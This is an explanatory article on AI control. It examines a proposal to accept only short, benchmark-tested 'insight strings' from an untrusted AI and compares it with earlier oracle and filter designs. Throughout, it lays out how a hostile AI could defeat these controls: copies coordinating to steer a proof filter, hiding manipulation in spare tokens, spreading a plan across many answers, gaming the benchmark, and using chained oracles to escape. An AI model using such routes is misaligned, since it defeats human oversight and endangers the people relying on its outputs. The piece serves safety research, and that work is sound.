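# Short, information-dense messages from an untrusted AI as a safe source of human insight

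## How would a short string from an untrusted AI give people insight safely?

In AI safety research, an untrusted model is a highly capable AI that may have aims its users do not share. Its answers are hard to use safely because the model may have chosen them to influence whoever reads them. One proposal for getting useful ideas from such a model is to accept only very short texts and try each one on a weaker AI before any person sees it. The weaker AI reads the text and then takes a test, and people read only the texts that raise its score by a lot. The LessWrong user sudo makes this proposal in *All of sudo's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects sudo's posts on the forum, and calls the texts "context gems". A plainer name is "insight strings".

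### Why people would accept so little text

People have good reasons to want the work of very capable models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Marie_DB and colleagues (2026) on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses a plan in which AI research agents help to align superintelligent AI, which means making its aims match those of the people it serves. Any plan like this relies on models to help answer whether models can be trusted. A misaligned research agent, one that pursues aims its users do not share, could have a stake in the answer.

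The usual way to control a model's behavior is to have people rate its outputs and train it towards the ones they rate highly. The announcement for OpenAI's *Virtual Event* (2024), a talk by Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov, explains that this method depends on people being able to evaluate what the model did, and that a model well beyond human ability will do things too complex for people to evaluate reliably. If a person can't follow the argument for a result, their rating mostly measures how convincing the argument looked.

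A thirty-page research report written by a misaligned model could do damage even if every sentence in it were true, because the model selects which results to mention, which software to recommend and which risk to describe as negligible. A reader who cannot redo the reasoning has to trust those choices. Discarding the report removes the danger but also loses everything useful in it.

In this scheme, which is meant to fall between those two, sudo wants people to reach a given goal while receiving as little information from the model as possible. In other words, as much as possible of what the model sends should be helpful, which leaves it less room for "hijacking the human operators".

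### The terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so 20 tokens are roughly 15 words. A model's context is all the text it is given to produce an answer, including the instructions, the question and anything else its users have put in. Adding a sentence to the context can change the model's answers a lot without changing the model itself.

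A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers or automatic marking. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes ways to give a model hints in its context while it takes a benchmark, with a parameter H that sets how much help it gets. One method puts the first H fraction of a correct solution into the context before the model answers. Another puts in the whole solution but blanks out a fraction 1 − H of its words, chosen at random. At H = 0 the model gets no help, and at H = 1 it sees the full solution. A third method takes hints from a "teacher" that is stronger on the benchmark, either because it is a more capable model or because it has seen the solution.

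Truncation and blanking take the hint for each problem from that problem's solution, so it wouldn't be surprising if the hint helped. An insight string, however, has to help with a whole set of problems at once, and the model that writes it doesn't need to have seen any of them.

Held-out questions are test questions that played no part in producing or selecting the string. They matter because a string can do well on the questions people used to select it without being useful for anything else.

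A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and k bits can pick out one of 2^k messages, so ten bits can pick out one of 1,024. People who worry about what a model might send them can set a bit budget, a limit on how much information they accept from it.

### The loop, step by step

The weaker AI in the scheme is the checking model. The scheme takes for granted that this model is not working against its users, which is easier to believe of a modest system than of a very capable one. The loop then runs as follows:

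1. The untrusted model writes a short string about some field of problems. The string should contain an insight about the field.
2. A program places the string in the checking model's context.
3. The checking model takes a benchmark from that field. The program compares the result with the score the same model gets without the string, and the difference is the score gain.
4. The people who run the loop may reward the untrusted model according to the gain, which means training it to write more strings like the ones that scored well.
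5. People read the strings that are short and bring a large gain. They leave the rest unread.

In symbols, let A(s) be the share of benchmark questions that the checking model gets right with string s in its context, and A(∅) the share it gets right with no string. The score gain is

G(s) = A(s) − A(∅),

and a person reads s only if its length is at most some limit L and G(s) is at least some threshold g. The write-up gives no number for either one. It asks for strings that are "sufficiently short" and that "dramatically improve" the weaker model's performance, and the choice of numbers will be hard in practice. A lower L leaves the untrusted model less room for mischief, but also less room for an idea. A higher g makes each surviving string more impressive and means that fewer survive.

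Unlike ordinary human rating, the loop doesn't require anyone to understand a string in order to grade it, because the grade comes from checking answers against an answer key. If the untrusted model has noticed something that no human expert would recognise as important, the checking model's score could still go up. People would then have a reason to look at the string that didn't depend on how persuasive it sounded.

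The checking model has to be weak enough that people are willing to trust it and that it still gets plenty of questions wrong, but strong enough to act on a hint. A model that cannot do algebra will get nothing from fifteen words about a clever substitution.

Step 4 is optional, and the write-up describes a loop that would "train/use" the strong model. Without the reward, people could ask the untrusted model for many strings and keep the best. With the reward, training repeatedly pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, which is a much more intensive search. That search will find better insights if insight is the easiest way to raise the score, but otherwise it will find whatever is easier.

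A string of 15 words is too short for a non-trivial proof or a working program. It can name a method, warn of a common mistake or point to a connection between two problems, and a person then has to work out the rest. This seems intended. In another comment, sudo lists a preference for concise outputs among the research ideas worth pursuing and describes it as a way to shift cognitive labour to humans.

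### An invented example

Suppose that the untrusted model writes a 20-token string, and that this string raises the checking model's accuracy on a 1,000-question benchmark from 40% to 55%. These numbers are made up for illustration, and no one has run this experiment.

The checking model has gone from 400 correct answers to 550, a net gain of 15 percentage points. The string might have corrected 150 wrong answers and changed nothing else, or corrected 200 and made 50 right answers wrong.

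Luck can't plausibly explain a gain this large. If the two runs count as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.40 × 0.60/1000 + 0.55 × 0.45/1000), or about 2.2 points, so the gain is nearly seven standard errors. By contrast, roughly one useless string in twelve would gain 3 points or more by chance, so a loop that tried thousands of strings would find hundreds that did.

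The example deliberately doesn't specify what the 20 tokens are, because until step 5 of the loop, nobody knows anything about a string except its length and score.

### Where the scheme comes from

The source is thin. Its author calls the post "a really rough writeup" and put it together from old notes because a friend had asked for something short and public. It dates from 2023 at the earliest, and probably later, because its page lists the newest items first and it appears above an exchange about how much research safety groups had published in 2023. The notes are older, from what the post calls "a long time ago".

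The idea grew out of an earlier one that the post calls OSNR. Older comments by sudo discuss what seems to be the same proposal, in which an AI writes a plan, noise corrupts it, and people try to turn the result back into a sensible plan they could carry out. The hope was that noise would damage a treacherous plan more than an honest one. When another user doubted that this would hold for an AI far above human intelligence, sudo granted that the effect might matter less as intelligence increases, but thought the intuition should survive in principle. The same doubt applies to insight strings, since they also rely on output restrictions to contain an AI that may be much better than its users at working within them.

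sudo heard only afterwards that the scheme resembled older ideas of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, including imitative generalisation, in which an AI searches for written knowledge that helps people make accurate predictions. The scheme is also related to low-bandwidth oracles, question-answering AIs that can reply in only a few bits.

The post describes the loop, includes a flow chart that the author had the chatbot Claude draw, and lists open questions: which fields of problems to use, what restrictions besides shortness to put on the strings, what information the strings might contain, and how a hostile superintelligence would try to take over the world from inside such a setup. It contains no experiments, and the author asks for any empirical evidence that the scheme would work but offers none. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from work that other people did for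 other purposes, and how well that work carries over has to be judged case by case.

### What has to be true for it to work

Four assumptions hold the scheme up, and it needs all of them.

People want understanding, but the loop measures test scores, so the scheme assumes that *a score gain shows real insight*. In the invented example, the 20 tokens might name a method that solves a whole class of problems. They might also give away something about this test, or be an odd phrase that triggers a better response in this model. The gain is 15 points in all three cases. In replies to sudo on the post, gwern asked why the loop would not simply produce the usual adversarial gibberish, and Chris_Leong expected rules of thumb that work only on the benchmark.

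Even if the insight is real, the scheme assumes that what helps the checking model also helps people. This assumption can easily fail. For example, if the checking model was losing 15 points because it never rechecked its arithmetic, a string advising it to do so would raise its score but teach a mathematician nothing. The string might also be a technical term that calls up a large body of knowledge in a model that has read the literature but means nothing to a person who hasn't. Testing people as well would show whether the string helps them, but they would have to read it before taking the test, and reading it could already have harmed them.

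The safety case therefore depends heavily on the third assumption, that *a short enough string cannot do serious harm*. The benchmark measures how much a string helps, so a good score is no evidence that the string does nothing else. If five of the 20 tokens in the example produce the whole gain, the untrusted model can use the other 15 for anything. Training for a high score may reduce the number of spare tokens, but nothing in the loop guarantees this, and the only firm limit is the string's length. With 15 tokens, the model could not run a long campaign of persuasion, but it could recommend a particular piece of software or tell a research team which line of work to drop. How much harm that could do depends on who reads the string and what they have the power to do.

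The last assumption is that *the model does not spread a plan over many strings*. A single insight would hardly justify building the loop, so anyone who runs it will want many. Five hundred strings of 20 tokens make 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, which is the length of a long essay, all of it from an untrusted model. Each string could be harmless on its own. The model might not even need to remember earlier strings, if separate copies of it could each work out which piece of the plan to supply. A bit budget for the whole series would limit this, but each insight that people accept would then leave fewer bits for later ones.

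## Which earlier designs tried to get safe answers from an untrusted AI?

Since at least 2010, people have proposed ways to let a very capable AI solve a problem while giving it as little choice as possible over what its users read. Nobody has had a hostile AI to test these designs on, so the arguments about them are mostly about what such an AI would have reason to do. These designs matter for insight strings because sudo's scheme reuses several of their parts, some of which have known flaws.

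### A filter that outputs only yes or no

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than its users and wants to destroy them. It can communicate only through a filter program that the users control. The users also have some leverage, because the AI wants something else even more than their destruction. In the post's fairy-tale version, the AI is a genie that would rather go free in another world than die in its bottle. In a more realistic version, the AI wants people to press a reward button before they press a punishment button.

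If people want a proof of a theorem, the filter could automatically check every message and let through only valid proofs. But a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the AI could pick one that also contains a threat or a trick, for example encoded in unnecessary steps.

Christiano's remedy is to show people only whether the AI found a proof. The AI has ten minutes to give one to the filter, which outputs "yes" or "no" exactly when the time is up, so that the AI can't send a message through its timing. People reward the AI after a yes, destroy it after a no, and start a new copy for the next question. The filter checks the proof, so no copy can fake a yes. A copy can lie only by withholding a proof it could have found, which would forfeit the reward it wants most.

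People who can only learn whether a proof exists can still reconstruct it by asking enough questions. In an invented example, proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the theorem has no proof of one or two digits but three proofs of three digits: 011, 101 and 110. People first search for the length, then fix the digits from left to right, always trying 0 before 1.

| Question to a new copy | What an honest copy gives the filter | Output |
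|---|---|---|
| A proof of length 1? | nothing | no |
| A proof of length 2? | nothing | no |
| A proof of length 3? | any of the three | yes |
| Length 3, beginning with 0? | 011 | yes |
| Beginning with 00? | nothing | no |
| Beginning with 01? | 011 | yes |
| Beginning with 010? | nothing | no |
| Beginning with 011? | 011 | yes |

People now know the proof 011, and no copy chose it for them. The procedure always ends at the shortest proof the AI can find and, among proofs of that length, at the first in alphabetical order. If the AI would have preferred people to read 110, that preference made no difference. (This is no help if most correct answers are harmful anyway, as Christiano acknowledges.)

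A search like this needs up to about two questions per digit, which is too many for a very long proof. Christiano sketches a faster version that takes about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion digits. People first find the proof's length by repeated halving, which takes about 40 questions. They then add random constraints, each satisfied by about half of all possible proofs. If there are N valid proofs, about N/2^k of them should satisfy k constraints. It takes about 40 more questions to find the k that leaves only one proof. The filter can then let through a whole proof, since the AI has only one that would pass.

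### Why the filter fails

The scheme doesn't try to stop the copies from coordinating. In the discussion under the post, Christiano argued that they would have no reason to coordinate, because by the time a copy makes its choice, nothing the others do can make up for its being destroyed.

Suppose, though, that all the copies want people to read 110. People ask one copy for a proof beginning with 0. It has found 011 but gives the filter nothing, so people destroy it. The next copy supplies a proof beginning with 1. The copy after that withholds 101 when people ask for a proof beginning with 10, so they destroy it too. The last two copies hand over 110. People end up with a valid proof that the AI picked, and they can't tell either lie from an honest failure to find a proof.

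A copy that has already seen its question has a strong reason not to sacrifice itself like this. But it might choose a policy before it knows which question it will get. The honest run above and the coordinated run both have eight questions and four noes, so people destroy four of the eight copies in each. A copy choosing at that stage therefore has the same chance of surviving either way, and coordination also sends the message.

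Coordination can even reduce the number of copies destroyed. Once people know the length, each 1 in the final string leads to one destroyed copy, because people always try 0 first. If the valid proofs had been 011 and 100, coordinating on 100 would have meant three destroyed copies instead of four.

A comment under the post makes the general point that the copies might commit to cooperating before they look for a proof, when none of them knows whether it will win or lose. Other comments add that the copies wouldn't need to communicate, because near-identical copies can predict one another and could all settle on an obvious target, such as the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message.

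Christiano's first edit to the post compares his argument to a disputed claim about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the person to leave the first box. The money is already in place when the person chooses, so taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000, yet people who take only the second box end up much richer. Christiano rejects the conclusion that a rational AI would always take both boxes, and he saw that his argument about the copies had the same form. His second edit says the scheme "doesn't work at all" and credits remarks by the forum users Wei Dai and cousin_it.

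The insight-string loop is worse than the filter in one respect because it never tries to remove the untrusted model's choice. If a thousand strings would each raise the checking model's score by 15 points, the untrusted model can offer any of them. People could borrow Christiano's search and ask for the alphabetically first string that reaches the threshold. But copies of the untrusted model could still coordinate, and that string would probably be odd rather than the most enlightening.

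The filter's checker is also much simpler than the checking model. Proof checkers are short programs, so people have a fair chance of getting every line right. One commenter said very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines. The checking model is a neural network, which nobody can verify line by line.

### Problems with only one correct answer

One suggestion for fixing the filter was to ask only questions with a single correct answer, so that the copies have nothing to coordinate on. Christiano had already described such a rule in his preceding post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). People can look at an answer once a program has verified it, provided the problem has only one correct answer, because the AI could influence people by choosing among several.

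For example, the only way to write 8,051 as a product of primes in increasing order is 83 × 97. An AI asked for the factors can therefore manipulate the asker only by refusing to answer.

A stricter variant adds a gatekeeper, a program that has been formally proved correct. To ask a question, users must give the gatekeeper a proof that the problem belongs to the class UP ("unambiguous non-deterministic polynomial time"). For problems in UP, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and no instance has more than one solution that passes. The gatekeeper verifies the proof, sends the problem to the AI and checks the AI's answer. After exactly one hour, it releases either the valid answer or a notice that there isn't one yet.

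This design gives the AI almost no choice in what it writes, but the AI still runs on a physical machine. It might influence the outside world through the heat of its processor, or corrupt the memory in which the gatekeeper runs. To address part of this problem, Christiano proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, a technique that lets a computer run a program without being able to read it. People would decrypt the output only after an encrypted check had approved it. The methods known when he wrote were very inefficient, and he warned that the secret key might leak through the machine that handles it.

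The more basic limitation is that few interesting problems have provably unique answers. A commenter on the filter post suggested making the answer unique by asking for a proof and a second proof that the first is as short as possible. Christiano replied that a group of very capable minds might well prove a famous conjecture, but he doubted they could show that their proof was the shortest.

Insights are an especially bad fit because an untrusted model can word the same advice in many ways, even advice as simple as checking an equation's units before solving it. A trusted person might fix this by rewording every string. In the discussion of Christiano's encryption post, a commenter proposed something similar for a textbook written by an AI. Each generation of researchers would rewrite it for the next, in the hope of breaking any manipulative pattern. Christiano objected that a text able to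 take over one reader's mind could get that reader to write an equally harmful text for the next. This objection seems weaker for a 15-word string than for a textbook. But if harmful advice is the string's whole content, rewording can't remove it.

### Short answers from a list

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make pessimistic assumptions about oracles, which are AIs that answer questions. They assume that an oracle can be arbitrarily intelligent, that it would escape if it could, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it.

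Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list L of permitted answers, which excludes any such output. At the extreme, the list contains just "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, people can estimate the length K of the shortest message that could do harm and permit every shorter message.

An insight string is an answer of this general kind, but the possible answers are harder to check. People can read a list of 32 companies and satisfy themselves that no name on it is dangerous, but they can't read every possible 20-token string. They have to rely on an estimate of K instead, and Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for making one.

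A low-bandwidth oracle also needs a reward that tells it what people want to know. If L is a list of companies and the question is which stock will do best over the next week, the reward for choosing company o could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 32 companies, the best choice earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the tenth-best earns 22/31, or about 0.71.

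Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking an oracle questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. Otherwise, the answer could affect the outcome. If people hear that a stock will rise, they may buy it and make the prediction true, so the oracle could choose which future to bring about. Insight strings meet this condition easily, because the checking model's score doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the string afterwards.

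The reward must also be confined to a single episode, so that the oracle optimizes only the reward for its next answer and not the state of the world many questions later. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. Since 32 × 32 = 1,024, they could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. There is no problem if they can check the first half and settle its reward before they run the second oracle. But if they can only check both halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, even though each half is safe on its own. Both would do this if the message leads people to release them, because escape brings more reward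 than a correct answer.

In the insight-string loop, the checking model can take the benchmark as soon as a string arrives, so people can know the reward before they ask for another string. But the readers remember earlier strings, and a model that optimizes for more than its next reward could exploit that memory.

### Answers that earn nothing if anyone reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. Each time people ask it a question, there is a small chance of a random event called an erasure. If there is an erasure, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system later sets the oracle's reward by comparing its prediction with the real outcome. If there is no erasure, people shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. The oracle can therefore get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it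 gains nothing by writing one that manipulates people.

Let F be the quantity that people want to predict and o the oracle's answer. Let I be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the oracle answers with its true expectation of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². Suppose that a share price will be either 100 or 120, with equal probability, if nobody sees the prediction. Answering 110 gives an expected score of −100, while answering 120 gives −200, since half the time the answer is wrong by 20. The best answer is the average of F in a world where the prediction stayed secret.

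The world in which an oracle's prediction is erased can differ from the one in which people read it, as Armstrong and O'Rourke showed in a small experiment with 26 fictional companies. Their oracle, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, learned only from rounds in which its prediction was erased. In those rounds, company number i earned a profit of 26 − i. If the public saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6, and was predicted to earn 6, therefore earned 7.8.

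The network's squared error fell to zero on erased rounds but not on public ones. By the experiment's formula, a perfect prediction for the erased world is too low by 30% once the public sees it, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if all the companies come up equally often. The experiment illustrates what people give up with this design, but it doesn't test whether the design is safe, since a network that small couldn't manipulate anyone.

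Any reward for the untrusted model in the insight-string loop comes from an automatic test that ends before anyone reads the string. The loop resembles the counterfactual oracle in this respect. A model whose only goal was this reward would have no reason to influence its readers, however long its strings were. The length limit matters because people don't know whether that is the model's only goal.

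### What the oracle contest produced

In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong asked forum users for safe and useful questions to put to either kind of oracle and offered $1,000 in prizes. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) announced the winners.

Two entries shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. William_S proposed that the oracle criticise a plan for building a safe AI. People list lines of thought about what could be wrong with the plan, and the oracle picks one. They spend some time on that line and on another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its choice was more useful. In Wei_Dai's entry, people ask the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. It picks from a list of map coordinates combined with places to look, such as a basement or a browser history. People search there, and the reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover. Another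 entry uses the same method to find software bugs, with a list of code locations and bug types.

All three entries leave most of the work to people, as sudo wants, but people also supply the whole list that the oracle chooses from. In the plan-criticism entry, the oracle can direct attention to a worry that researchers have underrated, but it can't raise one that nobody had thought of. Entrants who asked for a useful answer in under 100 words had misunderstood the low-bandwidth design, which requires a list to choose from. An insight string is this sort of free answer, so it could be more valuable but is harder to vet.

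Wei_Dai also won the prize for the counterfactual oracle, with ideas for having it predict work that people would otherwise have done themselves. In one version, it predicts the best posts that an AI safety forum will publish over some future period, so people would read something close to what human researchers would have written without the oracle's help.

cousin_it also received $150 in the contest for finding a flaw in this kind of prediction. Suppose an oracle predicts what people will write a week from now, and those people have their own oracle that predicts the week after that. Messages can then travel backwards from one oracle to the next. If the chain reaches a future in which a hostile AI has taken control, that AI can write the message that arrives in the present. This can happen even if no oracle in the chain has bad aims. A partial fix from the discussion is to stop using such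 oracles for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure. Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. An oracle that recommends courses of action might steer people away from one that would stop a hostile AI, if that AI would later give the oracle the highest possible reward.

Another entrant, sandfort, suggested combining the two designs. Each oracle gives a short answer from a list, but people have to score it only if there is an erasure, which is rare. People can therefore run many oracles in sequence, stop at the first erasure, and usually collect a long answer made of short pieces. If each oracle has a 1% chance of erasure, a series of 20 would finish without one about 82% of the time. Sandfort thought the converted oracle was no safer than the original low-bandwidth oracle. Running many in sequence also loses most of the intended protection of short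 answers, because people read the whole series.

The hardest question in the contest discussion was how to get an AI whose goals are limited to one episode. In a contest entry, the user evhub proposed a system of oracles that help answer one another's questions, but conceded that it didn't guarantee what goals a trained model would have. A later comment in the same thread describes two possible models, one that values only its own reward and one that gives equal weight to the rewards of its copies. Tests on the training data could hardly distinguish them, but only the second would have a reason to help its copies by spreading a plan over several answers. The same problem applies to insight strings, because training on each string's score gain makes single-episode goals possible but doesn't rule out the others.

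### Asking people what is plausible

Another approach uses people's sense of what is plausible to choose among texts that fit the data equally well. Christiano came up with it, and Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). The method aims to give people a text z that conveys what an AI has learned from more data than they could study themselves and helps them make predictions.

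Barnes gives the example of a collection of dog photos labelled by breed. Every husky in it is standing on snow, but people also want to label a second collection in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary image classifier could learn that a photo with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. This rule works perfectly on the labelled photos but misses the huskies on grass. Even people who had never heard of huskies would find it silly.

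Imitative generalisation therefore looks for the text z that maximises

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

The prior is how plausible a person finds z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person assigns to the correct label y for photo x, taking z as given. The sum is over all the labelled photos.

Suppose there are 100 labelled photos and two candidate texts. The numbers are invented. People give the wolf description a prior of one in a thousand and the snow rule a prior of one in a million. With either text, they assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct label of every photo. In natural logarithms, the totals are:

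| Text z | Log prior | Log-likelihood of 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | −6.9 | −10.5 | −17.4 |
| "If the bottom of the photo is white, it's a husky" | −13.8 | −10.5 | −24.4 |

Both texts fit the labels equally well, so the wolf description is chosen because it has the higher prior probability. People then use it to label a sample of the new photos, including some of huskies on grass, and a model learns to imitate their labels and labels the remaining photos.

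However, the evidence from the labels can outweigh the prior. Snow is easier to recognise than a resemblance to a wolf, so people who follow the snow rule might be more confident. If they assigned a probability of 0.98 to each correct label, the log-likelihood would be −2.0 and the total −15.8, which is higher than the wolf description's total. With 100 photos, the snow rule scores higher once that probability exceeds about 0.964. With 1,000 photos, the threshold falls to about 0.906, because the evidence from the labels grows with the number of photos while the prior stays the same.

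The insight-string loop has no prior. It selects on the score gain, which plays a similar role to the likelihood. If every husky in the benchmark stood on snow, the snow rule and the wolf description could score equally well. The length limit wouldn't help, since the two are about equally short. Held-out questions wouldn't help either if they came from the same collection of photos. People would have to notice the problem when they read the string, which is easy with huskies but could be very hard in a field where nobody knows what a sensible rule looks like.

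People would take far too long to judge every candidate text against every photo, so models would learn to imitate human judgements of plausibility and of labels. People would keep supplying new judgements as the search moved to new texts. To make this easier, they would say which of two texts is more plausible rather than score each one. The model that imitates a human reader does much the same job as the checking model in sudo's scheme, but its training is meant to make it respond to a text as a person would. A checking model trained this way might be a better guide to what helps people, if the imitation was good.

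Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and much of the difficulty comes from the length of the text z. A text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be too long for anyone to read. People might use other AI systems to find the relevant parts, but those systems would have to be trustworthy too. Searching among possible long texts is also hard, because text doesn't provide the smooth gradient that guides neural network training. Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at any reasonable length. Diagrams might help explain dog breeds, but it is much less clear what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold.

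One alternative is to replace most of the text with a neural network whose parts carry labels, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People could then use the network's abilities without reading a description of every pixel calculation. The labels have to be right, but a network that detects snow would do just as well on the original photos if its label said "husky". The hope is that people would notice that nothing about ears or fur feeds into the supposed husky detector and judge the label implausible.

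A short string avoids most of the trouble with length, but it can't hold what a vision model knows.

The human prior is unreliable. People are bad at judging how likely even fairly simple claims are before they see evidence, which is a large part of why science needs experiments. Long texts are even harder to judge. If a text contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.00004, and real statements depend on one another in ways that nobody can keep track of. Defenders of the method reply that people have no better prior to use, and that people only need to say whether a change makes the text more or less plausible.

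For insight strings, the more serious concern is that a valuable insight may sound implausible. Adding a human prior to the loop would screen out some tricks like the snow rule, but it would also count against the discoveries that people most need help making. People, or a good imitation of them, would also have to judge strings before selection. If people did this themselves, they would read far more of the untrusted model's output than sudo's scheme allows.

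The table compares all of these designs with the insight-string scheme.

| Design | What it restricts | Who or what tests the answer | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's proof filter | Choice: people recover the shortest, alphabetically first proof | An automatic proof checker | Copies of the AI won't sacrifice themselves for a shared plan |
| Gatekeeper | Uniqueness: only problems with one valid answer | A formally verified program | Useful problems have provably unique answers |
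| Low-bandwidth oracle | The list of permitted answers, or their length | People or events, before the episode ends | Nothing on the list is dangerous, and the oracle cares about one episode |
| Counterfactual oracle | Reward: none for an answer that people read | An automatic system, after an erasure | The oracle cares only about its reward, and can't manipulate the system that pays it |
| Imitative generalisation | Plausibility: people must find the text believable | People, and models that imitate them | People can judge the text and use it |
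| Insight strings | Length | A weaker AI that takes a benchmark | A string that helps the weaker AI also helps people, and short strings do little harm, even in series |

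## How much can a short string carry, and does shortness make it safe?

The low-bandwidth oracle and the insight-string scheme both rely on the assumption that some messages are too short to do serious harm, but Armstrong and O'Rourke leave open how short that is. We can use information theory to calculate how many messages the untrusted model can choose from and how rare the harmful ones would have to be for that choice to be safe, but this can't settle the question by itself.

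### The bits in 20 tokens

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which is 2^17. Each token then carries at most 17 bits, so the 20 tokens in the earlier example carry at most 340 bits, enough for about 2 × 10^102 different strings. The exact vocabulary size hardly matters, because doubling it adds only one bit per token.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. Fluent English carries much less information because earlier words make later ones partly predictable. If a reader expects a word with probability p, the word carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries ten. The average per word over long texts is the entropy rate of the language.

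Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 how much information English text carries by asking people to guess the next character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) gives his estimate as about 1 bit per character. The 26 letters and the space would carry about 4.8 bits each if all were equally likely, so English uses only about a fifth of its capacity. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) counted 4.6 to 4.8 characters per token in Wikipedia articles and web pages with one common tokenizer. Twenty tokens are therefore about 94 characters, which carry about 94 bits by Shannon's estimate.

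Shannon's guessing game also works with language models, because they assign a probability to every possible next token. Zhong and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B over 925 Reddit stories and found an average of 2.56 nats per token. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is 3.7 bits per token, or 74 bits for 20 tokens.

Other methods give different figures. *Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate* cites two older estimates, one based only on word frequency and another from a model that uses the two preceding words. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the rate from how often sequences of characters recur, without a language model. It gives 0.77 bits per character for books from Project Gutenberg and 0.74 for long prose by GPT-5.

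| How the 20 tokens (15 words, 94 characters) are counted | Rate | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any token from a vocabulary of 131,072 | 17 per token | 340 |
| English words, by frequency alone | 11.82 per word | 177 |
| English words, given the two words before | 7.74 per word | 116 |
| Shannon's guessing game | about 1 per character | 94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B on stories | 3.7 per token | 74 |
| Recurring character sequences | 0.74 to 0.77 per character | 70 to 72 |

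The lower figures probably understate what an insight string would carry. They are averages over long texts, and Scheibner and colleagues found that text becomes more predictable as the preceding text grows, up to about 10,000 characters. A standalone string has no preceding text. They also found that poems carry more information per character than web pages, and a string meant to be dense might resemble a poem more than a story. But readers know the string's field, which makes it easier to predict. Seventy-four bits is a reasonable working figure, but it could easily be off by tens of bits.

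The untrusted model also doesn't have to write average English. The scheme limits only length, so the model can use all 340 bits if odd strings score well. To prevent this, people could use a trusted language model to assign a probability to each string, and a program would discard every string with a probability below 2^−74. The probabilities of all 20-token strings add up to 1, so at most 2^74 of them can pass. This would make 74 bits a firm limit instead of an average for English, although it would also discard some strings that are unusual because they contain a new idea.

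### How many harmful messages are there to choose from?

Let f be the fraction of messages that would do serious harm if people read them. If an untrusted model can choose among 2^k messages, and these are a fair sample of all messages, the expected number of harmful ones is

2^k × f.

If f, the fraction of possible messages that are harmful, is one in a billion, a 20-bit choice contains about 0.001 harmful messages on average, so there is roughly a 99.9% chance that the model has nothing harmful to send. A 40-bit choice contains about 1,100. A hostile model needs only one, and a very capable one could presumably find it. The risk rises from negligible to near-certain over a fairly narrow range around 30 bits.

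The same calculation applies to useful messages. If a fraction g of messages would bring a large score gain, a limit of k bits allows about 2^k × g of them. The limit has to be large enough for this number to be at least 1, but small enough for the number of harmful messages, 2^k × f, to be well below 1. This is possible only if useful messages are much more common than harmful ones. If g were one in a trillion and f one in a billion, people would have to allow 40 bits to expect even one useful message, and those 40 bits would also allow about 1,100 harmful ones.

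The benchmark should help, because a harmful string also has to raise the checking model's score before anyone reads it. If usefulness and harm were statistically independent, the expected number of strings with both properties would be 2^k × f × g. The table uses invented values of one in a billion for f and one in a million for g.

| Bits of choice | Harmful | Useful | Both harmful and useful |
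|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.000000001 |
| 30 | 1 | 1,100 | 0.000001 |
| 40 | 1,100 | 1.1 million | 0.001 |
| 50 | 1.1 million | 1.1 billion | 1 |
| 74 | 19 trillion | 19 quadrillion | 19 million |

On these numbers, the benchmark lets people accept 40 bits at the same risk as 20 bits without it. A string needs about 20 bits to be useful and about 30 to be harmful, so it needs about 50 to be both. Below 50 bits, a hostile model usually can't find a string that both passes the benchmark and does harm. But 40 bits is only about 11 tokens of fluent English, or eight words. Twenty fluent tokens allow millions of strings that are both useful and harmful, and 20 unrestricted tokens allow vastly more.

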